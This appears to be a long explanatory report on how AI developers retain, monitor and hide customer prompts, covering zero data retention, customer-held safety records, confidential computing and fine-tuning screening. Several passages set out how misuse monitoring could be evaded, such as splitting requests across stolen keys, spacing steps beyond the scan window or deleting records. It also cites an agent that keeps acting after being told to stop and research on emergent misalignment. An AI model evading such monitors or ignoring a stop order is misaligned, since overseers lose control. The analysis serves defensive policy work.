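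Anthropic was more open with Fable 5. When a request raises suspicions of distillation, a less capable model may answer it, and according to obsecurus, the user is told. Copiers can learn from this that they are suspected, but honest customers get a chance to complain.

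## Zero data retention and Anthropic's 30-day rule

A developer can link requests only if it keeps something from each of them. Some business customers have zero data retention (ZDR), which means the provider does not keep prompts and responses after processing a request. In June 2026 Anthropic stopped honouring ZDR for its most capable models because it considered stored traffic essential to safety. Twelve weeks later it restored ZDR for some of the customers who had lost it.

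### What ZDR deletes and what it leaves

If the accounting firm with the tax-help app gets zero data retention from OpenAI, the woman's question and any tax return she attaches still reach OpenAI's servers in full, and OpenAI's classifiers can still score them. But OpenAI leaves the text out of its abuse-monitoring logs, which would otherwise hold it for up to 30 days.

OpenAI also offers modified abuse monitoring, which keeps customers' text out of the same logs but leaves the API's storage features working. The firm could then still have OpenAI store the model's answers for later retrieval, whereas under ZDR OpenAI ignores any instruction to store them.

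| What OpenAI holds | Default | Modified abuse monitoring | ZDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in abuse-monitoring logs | Up to 30 days | None | None |
| Answers from the Responses API | At least 30 days, unless switched off | At least 30 days, unless switched off | Not stored |
| Images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material | Kept for review | Kept for review | Kept for review |
| Account and usage data | Kept | Kept | Kept |

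The images are an exception because US law requires OpenAI to report such material.

ZDR also has gaps that a customer could easily miss. It does not cover every endpoint, so documents that the accounting firm uploads through OpenAI's Files endpoint stay there until someone deletes them. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, Anthropic keeps batches of requests for 29 days, and customers cannot rely on the API to reject a feature that ZDR does not cover. Google keeps a customer's prompts and answers for 30 days if the customer's model looks things up in Google Maps, according to Business Standard.

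Some data remains even when ZDR works as intended. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers, and it can store text when required by law or when needed to combat misuse. OpenAI excludes "customer content" from its logs but describes classifier outputs as metadata derived from that content, which suggests it keeps them too. Account data can also leak. In November 2025 an attacker copied identifying details of some API users from Mixpanel, an analytics company that OpenAI used, but got no prompts or API keys.

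Customers need approval for ZDR, and neither company offers it on consumer chat plans. OpenAI makes approved customers responsible for their own users' conduct. It can withdraw ZDR from a customer on particular models, with written notice, if it needs to investigate or prevent severely risky activity. OpenAI may then store content that its classifiers flag, and its staff may read it.

### Screening each request once

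A classifier that reads requests before deletion can assess the woman's third question together with her first two, because with a stateless API each request includes the earlier conversation. A coding agent that works for an hour in one session also sends much of its history with every request. The developer can refuse a bad request, hold back the answer or record a score against the account.

Those scores remain useful after the text is gone, since the earlier calculation about an attacker's 80 requests used only scores. But a developer that kept only scores could not tell that all 80 requests concerned the same company, or that 60 of them were rewordings of one prompt, unless the classifier was designed to record those details.

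Nobody can check the scores against the text afterwards, either. Suppose an account collects 300 flags in one night. It might belong to an attacker looking for wording that gets past the model's refusals, or to a game studio whose monsters' combat statistics trigger the flags. A reviewer with the text could probably tell which within a minute. Without it, the developer has to ask the customer for an explanation or restrict the account based on the flags alone.

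Deletion also prevents investigators from searching old traffic. If they learn in August how a group of attackers works, they can look for the same methods from then on, but they cannot find out who was using them in July.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges the same weakness in the safety systems OpenAI had been using with ZDR, which evaluated each interaction individually. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters the example of someone who might ask about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and, in a later one, about remote access or what security tools can detect (Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*).

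### The rule of June 2026

Anthropic's rule took effect on 9 June 2026. It applied to Claude Mythos 5, which only approved partners could use, and to Claude Fable 5, a generally available version of the same underlying model with more safeguards. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* required prompts and answers to be stored for 30 days on every platform offering these models, including those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic planned to apply the rule to later models with similar capabilities.

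Nothing changed for consumers, because Anthropic already kept their chats. The rule affected organisations with ZDR, and Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* pointed out that the rule overrode their existing agreements. They could keep ZDR on older Claude models. They could also switch on retention in one workspace, a separate division of their account, and use the new models only there.

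Anthropic's main reason was that some attacks are visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for instance, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping the model will answer one. The company also mentioned state espionage and data extortion. In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* added that criminals had stolen business customers' credentials, and that agents could take destructive actions on their own during cyberattacks.

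The point about agents supports long storage less directly than the other points do, because an agent's requests usually include much of the session's history. Investigators would still want the text afterwards to establish what the agent did and what its user asked for.

The point about credentials has good independent support. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* reported that attackers stole a key from the evaluation group METR after a researcher put a poorly secured app online in March 2026, and used the key for three weeks. METR said the attackers' use was hard to tell apart from its own because its researchers routinely send large volumes of requests. The magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* reported that an October breach at OpenCode, which makes software for coding agents, may have exposed keys that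 customers had saved for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models.

Anthropic promised that by default none of its staff could read the stored text. If an automated system flagged something, a small group of approved reviewers could open it, and a log that they could not alter would record each access. Anthropic would delete the data after 30 days unless its systems had flagged it or the law required the company to keep it. It also said it would not train models on business customers' data without permission.

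In an August risk report that Axios quoted, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". It saw real risks to its business, especially if competitors did not adopt a similar rule, but considered the rule "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests".

### Banks object and OpenAI keeps ZDR

Anthropic consulted more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators classify as globally systemically important. It says these customers generally understood why stored data was useful for security, but many, especially regulated firms, had difficulty using a model that required data retention.

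Some objections were about paperwork, since a bank that lets another company store sensitive data may have to notify all of its own customers and update its contracts. Others were about who would read a flagged conversation. Law firms hold privileged documents, banks hold information that could move share prices, and drug companies hold safety reports. Anthropic's reviewers lack the training and clearance that these companies' own reviewers have to read such material.

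On 19 August, about a week after Anthropic's risk report, OpenAI announced that it would continue to offer ZDR for its most advanced models. Like Anthropic, OpenAI said that some of the most serious risks become clear only when several interactions are viewed together, and it was testing a way to look for such patterns without giving its staff access to the text. It also said, without naming Anthropic, that some recent models had come with retention requirements that conflicted with many organisations' security obligations.

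### The reversal of 1 September

When Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 on 1 September, it announced a replacement system that would keep the monitoring records in cloud storage controlled by the customer. Until that system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with ZDR.

Anthropic's *Covered Models* offers the temporary arrangement only for Fable models, although Willing (2026) included Mythos in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. The arrangement is meant for customers' internal business applications, but some products built on Claude can extend it to their own business customers. Anthropic can withdraw it, and real-time classifiers still screen requests. The 30-day rule remains the default for everyone else, and Anthropic extended it to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November.

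Anthropic has said that it expected the rule to hurt its business and that many customers found it hard to accept. Its statements, including the September announcement, do not show how much business it lost. Willing and Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* both attribute the change to customer pushback. Their explanation is an inference, but it is probably right, since Anthropic's most important competitor had just declined to follow.

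The evidence that customers restricted their use is harder to interpret. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* relayed a report by The Information in mid-September and attributed the problem to Anthropic's June rule. But the companies' main fear was that AI developers would train models on their intellectual property, which the rule did not permit. Some may have distrusted the promise not to train on it, or may have been worried about AI developers in general.

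Anthropic had judged a signal necessary for safety, but its customers made that signal hard to collect. In its September announcement, Anthropic still maintains that effective detection requires storing data "for a meaningful period of time". Yet it agreed to serve eligible customers for months with only the checks it had called insufficient. It may have reasoned that large, known companies using Claude internally were unlikely to attack anyone. That would be sensible for the companies' employees, but it does little to address the risk from a criminal who has stolen one of their keys.

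### The risk that someone steals the prompts

The strongest argument against retention is that attackers can't steal records the provider hasn't kept. Suppose a bank sends 10,000 requests a day and an attacker gets into the provider's systems for one day. Under ZDR, the attacker can copy that day's 10,000 requests. If the provider also stores the previous 30 days of requests and the attacker reaches the store, the attacker can copy 310,000. Lawyers can also demand stored text. The 2025 court order to preserve OpenAI's deleted chats exempted customers with ZDR.

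HD Moore, chief research officer at the security firm Dragos, has tested what happens to prompts after they leave the customer. His team sent nearly two million prompts to AI providers between July and November 2026, according to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*. Each prompt contained a planted secret, such as a unique web link or a seemingly valid key to an Amazon cloud account. Each secret appeared in only one prompt, so if it was used, the researchers could identify which request had leaked. The team traced about 2,000 routes from customer to model, according to McDaniel (2026), *Dragos Canary Study*.

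The researchers found signs that attackers had broken into at least three hosting companies, none of which knew until the researchers told them. The attackers took a couple of hundred Amazon keys, tried some of them within hours, and used them for tens of thousands of calls to Amazon's services. The hosts processed real customers' prompts alongside the planted ones, so the attackers almost certainly copied the customers' prompts too.

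OpenRouter, the gateway that carried the test prompts, removed three providers. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* identifies them as Together AI, Phala and Novita, although Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* notes that neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has named them. All three have disclosed incidents:

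| Company | What happened | Would deleting prompts at once have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | A coding agent exposed a credential, and an outsider downloaded stored samples of prompts from June and July | Yes |
| Phala | An attacker controlled a server while it was processing requests in October, and possibly into November | No |
| Novita | A routing mistake sent some requests to another company, MiniMax, from May to November | No |

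Together AI's loss is what opponents of retention fear. The other two happened while requests were in transit or in use, when even a provider with perfect ZDR must have the text. Moore also found that the host had rejected some of the stolen requests before any model ran, according to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, which suggests that the thieves were copying requests as they arrived and didn't need a stored log.

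The study also suggests that users can't rely on a ZDR setting. From July to October, systems at one Chinese AI laboratory opened the secret links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked ZDR or "no data collection". Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* describes a case in which someone in China opened a link 24 days after the researchers sent it. OpenRouter has since suspended the ZDR label for 125 endpoints, some of them only as a precaution. McDaniel, whose employer sells software that keeps secrets out of prompts, concludes that a privacy setting binds only the first company that receives the prompt.

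The leaks that Dragos traced came mainly from smaller hosts and resellers, so they don't show how safe a 30-day log would be at Anthropic. Moore advises customers who cannot run their own models to deal directly with a major provider. But the study does show that thieves want prompts and act on them quickly, so a month of banks' and hospitals' prompts in one place would be an attractive target.

Another objection is that the rule affected the wrong customers. Organisations with ZDR had already gone through an approval process, and Anthropic was already storing most other customers' traffic. Criminals could also avoid the rule by using older Claude models, which it did not cover, or open-weight models.

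### What deletion costs when a key is stolen

The reply is that an approved customer's key is worth stealing because the developer trusts the account. If a thief takes the accounting firm's key and calls the API from another computer, the requests never pass through the firm's server, so the firm's logs will contain no sign of them, however carefully it keeps them. The developer is then the only honest party that has the text, and under ZDR it deletes that text.

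The thieves used METR's key for three weeks. A 30-day log would still have held their first requests on the last day of the theft, so investigators could have read everything and warned any targets. With ZDR, METR and the developer would have known little more than that someone had used about $600,000 worth of credits. Someone still has to notice the theft before the 30 days run out, though, and METR's experience suggests that a thief can hide in a busy account for weeks.

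The two risks also fall on different people. Theft of stored prompts mainly harms the customer and its clients, while an unnoticed attack may harm a hospital or school that has no contract with the developer and had no say in whether the developer kept records. A bank can reasonably decide how much risk to take with its own secrets, but not how much risk a hospital or school should bear.

This is a good argument for keeping a record somewhere, but a weaker one for keeping it at Anthropic. The regulated firms mostly objected to an outside company storing their data and to outsiders reading it. Many of them already monitored their own employees for misconduct and told Anthropic they wanted help doing the same for AI agents.

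## Monitoring records that the developer cannot read

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each built a system that keeps the text zero data retention (ZDR) would delete but prevents the developer's own staff from reading it. Software searches the stored text for patterns across requests and reports what it finds. OpenAI is also testing a way to hide prompts from the company while the model processes them.

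### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

Suppose the accounting firm with the tax-help app has ZDR from OpenAI and adds Private Safety Processing, which OpenAI previewed in August and began rolling out in September. The firm must then set up storage under its own control, according to OpenAI's API documentation.

OpenAI screens and answers the woman's question as it would under ordinary ZDR. The firm's storage holds the text afterwards, and OpenAI's software can examine it together with related requests and follow an agent through a long task. In its August preview, OpenAI gave the example of an agent that keeps acting after someone has told it to stop.

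If the software finds a likely problem, the firm gets the full alert and can investigate it in its own records. OpenAI gets only the problem's category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to restrict the firm. Its staff can't see the text unless the firm chooses to share some of it, for example to appeal. The usual exception for images of possible child sexual abuse still applies.

These promises cover access by people, but *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* points out that the developer's software still has to unlock the text to scan it, wherever the text is stored. The firm therefore has to trust that this software sends OpenAI only the category and severity.

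### When OpenAI withdraws ZDR

When OpenAI uses its right to withdraw ZDR from a customer for a particular model, it moves the customer to Private Retention or Safety Retention, both of which are less private:

| Arrangement | Where the text is | Who at OpenAI may read it |
|---|---|---|
| ZDR with Private Safety Processing | The customer's storage | Nobody, apart from flagged images |
| Private Retention | Encrypted logs that OpenAI manages | Nobody, unless the law requires it |
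| Safety Retention | OpenAI's storage, for content that classifiers flag | Reviewers |

OpenAI's documentation sets the condition of severely risky activity, described earlier, only for Safety Retention and not for Private Retention, which the company used to call "Eyes Off". OpenAI could therefore apply Private Retention to a customer that has done nothing suspicious, perhaps because OpenAI is worried about a new model.

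The August preview described an option in which OpenAI would store the text but the customer would control the encryption keys, the secret values needed to read the text. The documentation's short description of Private Retention mentions encryption but not who holds the keys. This matters to a customer such as a bank because encryption offers little protection against a company that has the keys.

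Private Retention may also omit some text. For the Responses API, OpenAI may keep only flagged content and a sample of other requests. If it sampled one request in ten, the log would contain about eight of the attacker's 80 faintly suspicious requests from the earlier calculation, and the probability calculated from them would fall from about 96% to about 0.004%. OpenAI could avoid most of this loss of evidence by keeping a running score for the requests it does not store.

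Only three endpoints in OpenAI's table are eligible for Private Retention or Safety Retention, compared with 13 for ZDR. If OpenAI moved the accounting firm to Private Retention, the arrangement could still cover the firm's text questions, but not a voice feature built on the Realtime endpoint.

### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic opened the public beta of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on 23 November. Customers that use it with Mythos and Fable models must still keep prompts and responses for 30 days, but they can keep them in their own cloud accounts, as Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, reported. If the accounting firm used Claude this way, its data would go through these steps:

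1. Anthropic's real-time safeguards screen the request and Claude answers it.
2. The system writes an encrypted safety record to the firm's cloud storage and deletes its temporary copies. The record can include the prompt, the response and the model's reasoning, according to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026).
3. Anthropic's software occasionally scans the stored records for about 15 minutes, looking for signs of sophisticated attacks.
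4. If it finds any, it creates an alert record containing the category of harm, the status of the case and the IDs of the flagged transcripts. The alert record contains no prompts or responses. The firm can collect it from its storage or through an API and load it into its security software.
5. The firm's security staff review the flagged transcripts and report back to Anthropic, as Abdullahi, in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, describes.

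Exame reports that the firm's own staff cannot directly read the safety records either. They may have to use the IDs to find the conversations in the firm's ordinary logs. If so, a firm without good logs would struggle to investigate. Anthropic may have sealed the records partly to protect Claude's reasoning, which a competitor could use to train a model.

The 30-day store limits how far back a scan can reach, but a scan may cover a shorter period. In September, Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) noted that Anthropic had not disclosed how long a period its software would analyse at once. An attacker who waits longer than that period between steps is more likely to go unnoticed.

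Customers on Amazon Bedrock or Google's managed service do not send this data to Anthropic. Pogorelec reports that Amazon and Google operate the safeguards within their own environments, and that neither their staff nor Anthropic's can review the conversations. This is a change for Bedrock customers, because under the standard rules for Fable 5.1, Amazon's staff may review prompts and outputs that Bedrock keeps for up to 30 days, according to IT Brief Australia.

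The system costs nothing beyond the customer's cloud bill, but according to Anthropic's documentation, it does not work with batch processing or Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service for agents. It also does not cover files that a customer uploads separately or the user profiles that record whom a customer is serving. Anthropic could therefore have the name of a company that a reseller serves but be unable to read anything that company's employees asked.

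Anthropic also reserves the right to keep flagged prompts and outputs for up to two years, even for customers with ZDR. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic keeps no copies once the text is in the customer's storage. Both statements can be true if the right covers only text that the real-time safeguards flag before the transfer, but a cautious customer should get written confirmation of that limit.

### Does Anthropic get the alert?

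Accounts from September and November differ on whether Anthropic gets an alert. In its September announcement, Anthropic said that flags would go directly to the customer, whose staff would handle them. Help Net Security likewise reported that the signal goes to the customer and that nobody at Anthropic reads it. But in November, Jon Turow, who leads safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models, told Metz that Anthropic would also get an alert, but without access to the related data. Abdullahi also reports that Anthropic receives metadata from the monitoring.

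Anthropic may have changed the design, or the September announcement may have left out the second alert. The November accounts are probably more reliable because they describe the released product.

If alerts went only to the customer, Anthropic could not tell a month with no alerts from one in which the customer ignored 50. If Anthropic receives alerts too, it can at least ask the customer what happened or suspend the account.

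### Private Inference and confidential computing

Encrypting stored text does not protect it while a computer is using it. An ordinary server has to hold a user's question in readable form in its memory to answer it, and an attacker who controls the server can copy the question from there. The break-in at Phala exposed requests in this way.

Confidential computing is meant to close this gap. The program runs in a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of the hardware whose contents neither the rest of the machine nor the server's administrators can read. OpenAI's Private Inference uses this technique, and Apple does something similar for Siri requests that it processes in the cloud, according to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026).

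A customer on the other side of the world needs some way to know that the isolated area exists and contains the promised program. Remote attestation provides it. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes how this works on the company's AI chips:

1. During manufacturing, NVIDIA builds a secret signing key into each chip, where no software can read it.
2. Before the program receives any secrets, the chip and the server's main processor produce signed reports of their hardware and software.
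3. A verification service compares the reports with a list of known good values.
4. If everything matches, the isolated area receives the keys it needs to decrypt the model or other data.

A service can use the same check to protect prompts, by encrypting them so that only a program that has passed it can decrypt them. The check usually happens once, at startup, so it does not delay each question. NVIDIA, which sells the chips, says that performance in this mode can reach 98% of normal.

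Attestation shows which program is running, but not whether the program is safe. If the approved program sent OpenAI a copy of every prompt, it would still pass attestation. Somebody has to inspect the program, both initially and after every update. Flaws in the program can also leak data. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* lists such flaws among the problems its approach does not cover, along with attacks on availability and on storage or networks outside the isolated area.

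Hiding prompts in this way also limits where OpenAI can run its safety checks. A classifier on an ordinary OpenAI server could not read the woman's question, so it would have to run inside the same isolated area as the model or in another one that had passed attestation. It could then block a bad answer before it left the area, or send out a category and severity without the text. To compare her question with earlier ones, software in the isolated area could fetch the older text from the accounting firm's storage and decrypt it there. OpenAI probably plans something similar, since it presents Private Inference and Private Safety Processing as two parts of one package.

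In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues that encryption, confidential computing and attestation can support strong safeguards without routine human access to data. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the challenges. Illegal images are another, because a system that hides everything from OpenAI's staff would need an exception for them.

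Private Inference is at a much earlier stage than the other two systems. In late November a small group of companies had access, and OpenAI had set no date for a wider launch. Organisations whose work depends on secrecy are obvious potential customers. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models with puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 under the 30-day rule because doing so would have exposed its private questions.

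### Who sees what, and who can act

| | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text while the model runs | Readable on OpenAI's servers | Readable on Anthropic's or the cloud company's servers | Hidden from OpenAI |
| Stored text | With the customer, or encrypted at OpenAI | With the customer for 30 days | Depends on the storage arrangement |
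| What the customer gets | Full alert | Alert record with transcript IDs | Probably a full alert |
| What the developer gets | Category and severity | Alert without the text | Probably category and severity |

Under the first two systems, the customer can act against an individual employee or end user. The developer can restrict or suspend the customer, but must do so without reading the conversation. Its real-time classifiers still screen individual requests, so the main loss is that its staff cannot examine suspicious patterns.

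### Attacks spread over several customers

Storing the text with customers also divides the evidence among them. Anthropic and OpenAI both cite coordination across accounts as a reason for looking at requests together. But neither company says in its announcement that its software will compare one customer's text with another's, and banks would probably object to such comparisons.

Suppose a criminal splits the 80 requests from the earlier calculation among keys stolen from eight companies. If each company's records are in a separate store, no scan finds enough to raise an alert, so the developer receives no signals and has none to combine.

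If the criminal were less careful, the developer might receive eight alerts about cyber misuse in one week, which would be worth investigating. But the developer could not tell from the categories alone whether all eight involved the same target. The software could add a hash of the target's web address to each alert so that the developer could look for matches. But hashed web addresses have the same weakness as hashed email addresses, so the developer could work out which targets its customers were dealing with.

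Account data is more useful here. Anthropic identified the companies copying Claude partly from request metadata, and zero data retention (ZDR) does not remove account and usage records. If requests using several stolen keys come from the same network address, the developer can link the keys without reading any prompts.

### Settling false alarms

Suppose a bank runs 10,000 agent sessions a day and the software wrongly flags one in 2,000. That would produce five false alerts a day, or 1,825 a year. Reviewing them at 20 minutes each would take an hour and 40 minutes a day. If the bank has one real attack a year, an employee who closed every alert without looking would be right more than 99.9% of the time. Help Net Security warned security managers that they would now have to staff the alert queue.

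The bank's employees can readily judge an alert because they can ask a colleague whether a strange session was an authorised security test. They may find it harder to convince the developer that an alert was false. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted that OpenAI's preview gave little detail on false positives beyond saying that customers could share information to appeal.

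Deciding whether to show OpenAI a flagged conversation is awkward for some customers. A law firm whose research on a hacking case triggers a high-severity alert could clear itself by sharing the conversation, but the conversation might contain a client's privileged documents. If the firm refused, OpenAI would have to either trust its explanation or restrict its access based only on the alert's category and severity. Letting an independent reviewer with legal clearance read disputed cases would help, but it would add some expense and delay.

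### Customers that ignore alerts or break the rules

Alerts held by the customer work well against stolen credentials. If a thief is using a company's key, the company has a strong reason to respond, and its staff know which requests they didn't make. The alerts also help against a rogue employee, unless that employee works on the security team.

Alerts to the customer are much less useful when the customer is the wrongdoer. The customer learns from the alert that it has been noticed, and from the transcript IDs which conversations were responsible. It could then split the next attempt into smaller pieces or move the work to another company's model. An alert to the developer's own investigators would not give the customer this warning.

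The customer also controls the storage. According to Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys*, a customer can withdraw Anthropic's access to a key that the customer holds. Switching off retention should not let a customer evade monitoring, because Anthropic rejects requests to Fable 5 from organisations without the required settings. Deleting only the incriminating records would be harder to notice, unless the software separately counts the records that should be there.

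A customer might also ignore its alerts. Neither OpenAI's August announcement nor Anthropic's September one sets a deadline for responding. Anthropic's alert records include the status of each case, so if Anthropic receives this information, it could follow up on cases that stay open for weeks. A simple rule, such as suspending access if nobody reviews a severe alert within three days, would discourage customers from ignoring alerts.

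If a customer's alerts looked serious enough, OpenAI could go further and move the customer to Safety Retention, which would let its reviewers read newly flagged content. But it has to give written notice first, so a guilty customer would have time to stop. The reviewers also would not get the earlier text. The move is therefore more likely to prevent further misuse than to establish what already happened.

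Both companies limit the risk by offering these systems only to approved customers, as with ordinary ZDR. Someone who opens a ChatGPT account under a false name is still subject to ordinary monitoring. A large bank is unlikely to attack a hospital, but it is harder to be confident about an approved company that serves thousands of its own users.

### What outsiders have checked

When *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* appeared, neither company had published an independent audit of its design or the specific criteria for flagging activity. OpenAI has since produced a technical white paper on Private Safety Processing. Experts can use a white paper to look for mistakes in a design, but they would need access to the running system to confirm that it follows the design.

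Customers have had some influence on the system's design. Eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, a group that includes the security chiefs of the largest US banks, helped define who would hold the data and the keys, what automated review could see, and when a person could look. Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe tried the system privately before the beta. Help Net Security rightly described the wider consultation as feedback from a self-selected group of large buyers. Those buyers had more reason to check that their secrets stayed private than to check that the software would catch an attack on somebody else.

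A customer and an auditor could test for missed attacks without access to anyone's confidential text. They could run a simulated attack through the customer's account, spread it over two weeks and several agents, and see whether an alert arrived. Dragos's planted secrets tested privacy in a similar way. The auditor could repeat the exercise with longer gaps between steps to find out how slowly an attacker would have to work to avoid an alert. Publishing the exact result would help attackers, so the auditor might publish only whether the system met an agreed standard.

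*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* notes that neither company had addressed whether someone suing the AI developer could obtain logs held by its customers. If a bank stores 30 days of records, the other side in the bank's own lawsuits might also ask for them. Under ordinary ZDR, the bank could have chosen not to keep those records anywhere.

### Improving classifiers without reading their mistakes

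Pogorelec reports that Anthropic does not use the text in customers' storage to train models or classifiers. Anthropic can learn from customers' reports on their alerts, but if a customer reports only that 300 alerts were false, Anthropic won't know why. In an earlier case, Anthropic needed to know what flagged conversations were about to discover that its classifiers were flagging the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. Customers may also be too quick to call an alert false, since the alternative is to admit that one of their employees or agents did something wrong.

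Missed attacks are a bigger problem because they produce no alert for anyone to report on. The developer can look for them in traffic it is still allowed to read, such as consumer chats, or write artificial attacks. Neither closely resembles the traffic of an agent working inside a bank's payment system. Customers can volunteer examples, but only if they notice the attack some other way and agree to share it.

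Some of this work could happen without human readers. The sample OpenAI may keep under Private Retention includes requests that no classifier flagged. A slower, more capable model could reread the sample and count the cases the classifier missed. OpenAI could then adjust the classifier and measure whether the count fell, although its staff could not check the second model's judgements against the text.

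## Fine-tuning through a developer's own service

Hosted fine-tuning gives a developer more text to read, whereas zero data retention (ZDR) and customer-held records leave it with less. The developer must receive a customer's examples to train a model on them, and it can test the altered model before anyone uses it. But two sets of experiments suggest that a reviewer could read every training example and still be wrong about how the model will behave.

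### From training file to tuned model

Suppose the accounting firm wants its tax-help app to answer the way its own accountants do. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes roughly these steps:

1. The firm writes a file of sample questions with the answers it wants. The minimum is 10 examples, and OpenAI suggests starting with 50.
2. The firm uploads the file and chooses a model to train.
3. OpenAI adjusts the model's weights so that its answers become more like the firm's.
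4. OpenAI tests the tuned model in 13 safety categories, including hate, violence and instructions for self-harm. If too many answers in one category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the firm which category it was.
5. The firm's server sends the woman's questions to the tuned model, which has its own model ID.

In a second method, the customer supplies a grader, a program that scores the model's answers during training. According to OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the company automatically screens the training and test files for this method.

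When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's own service, the developer has the training file and the changed model, and can compare that model with the original. The training file shows what the customer wants the model to do every time, not just in a single API request.

Fine-tuning jobs are not eligible for ZDR, and OpenAI keeps the job and the uploaded file until the customer deletes them. But customers use the tuned model through endpoints that ZDR does cover. If the accounting firm had ZDR, OpenAI could have the training examples without having any of the later conversations with the model.

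### Who offers it in late 2026

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. It stopped accepting new customers in May 2026 and will stop accepting jobs from existing ones on 6 January 2027. Customers can keep using a tuned model until OpenAI retires the underlying model. OpenAI will retire GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, so a firm that tuned it on the last day could use the result for little more than a week. OpenAI's *Deprecations* listed an October shutdown for o4-mini, the only model available for the grader method.

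Microsoft offers fine-tuning through Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, and promoted the service in *Beyond the Prompt* (2026). The company's 2025 documentation describes two checks. If Microsoft finds harmful content above a set severity in the training data, the job fails and the customer learns which category of harm caused the failure. Microsoft also tests the tuned model for harmful answers before the customer can deploy it.

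Microsoft says it does not share customers' content or logs with the companies that developed the models it hosts. If the accounting firm fine-tuned an OpenAI model on Microsoft's service, Microsoft would have the training file and OpenAI would not.

An older policy brief from Stanford HAI, a research institute, listed OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon among the companies that offered fine-tuning or planned to.

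A determined customer can defeat data screening. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) got eight harmful models past existing checks. Even when a customer is honest, a developer may not be able to tell from the data what a model will learn.

### Models trained on insecure code

In 2025 Jan Betley and co-authors fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The users had not asked for flawed code, and the answers didn't mention the flaws. The tuned model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

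*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that the original researchers had picked afterwards for their interesting answers. The fairer estimate is the 6% rate on 48 questions chosen in advance.

The control conditions matter most to anyone who screens data. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model, and did not appear after training on secure code or on examples in which the user asked for insecure code for educational purposes. The educational examples contained the same flaws as the original insecure code, so a scanner that looked only for flaws in the code would have treated the two training sets alike.

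Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They also trained GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight fields, with about 6,000 examples for each. A model trained on bad car maintenance advice told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank or start a Ponzi scheme. Models trained on correct advice did not become misaligned. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurd advice, and it is harder for reviewers to spot.

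Other replications have been less consistent. Schreiber and Goldstein confirmed the effect in GPT-4o, but when they trained 12 open-weight models on insecure code, only two showed it in both training runs. Those two models each had more than 200 billion parameters, but size can't be the whole explanation. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), OLMo 3 7B, a much smaller open-weight model, gave misaligned answers more than 40% of the time after training on wrong advice. The type of bad data seems to matter at least as much as size.

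Wang and colleagues think that models learn to imitate many kinds of character from the text they first train on. A malicious or sarcastic character is more likely than a helpful assistant to give bad advice, so training on bad advice would strengthen that character, including its other habits. This would also explain why educational requests made a difference, since a helpful teacher might well write flawed code for a class. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that the training also damages the model's ability to keep different characters apart.

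An honest customer with a few errors in its file probably won't end up with a misaligned model. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, misalignment appeared once bad answers made up 25% of the health data or 75% of the code data. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that training on human-written web documents about villains and domination did not reliably cause misalignment, but training on artificial questions and answers based on the same documents did. If the accounting firm's file included a few answers based on last year's tax rules, its model would probably give a few outdated answers and otherwise behave normally.

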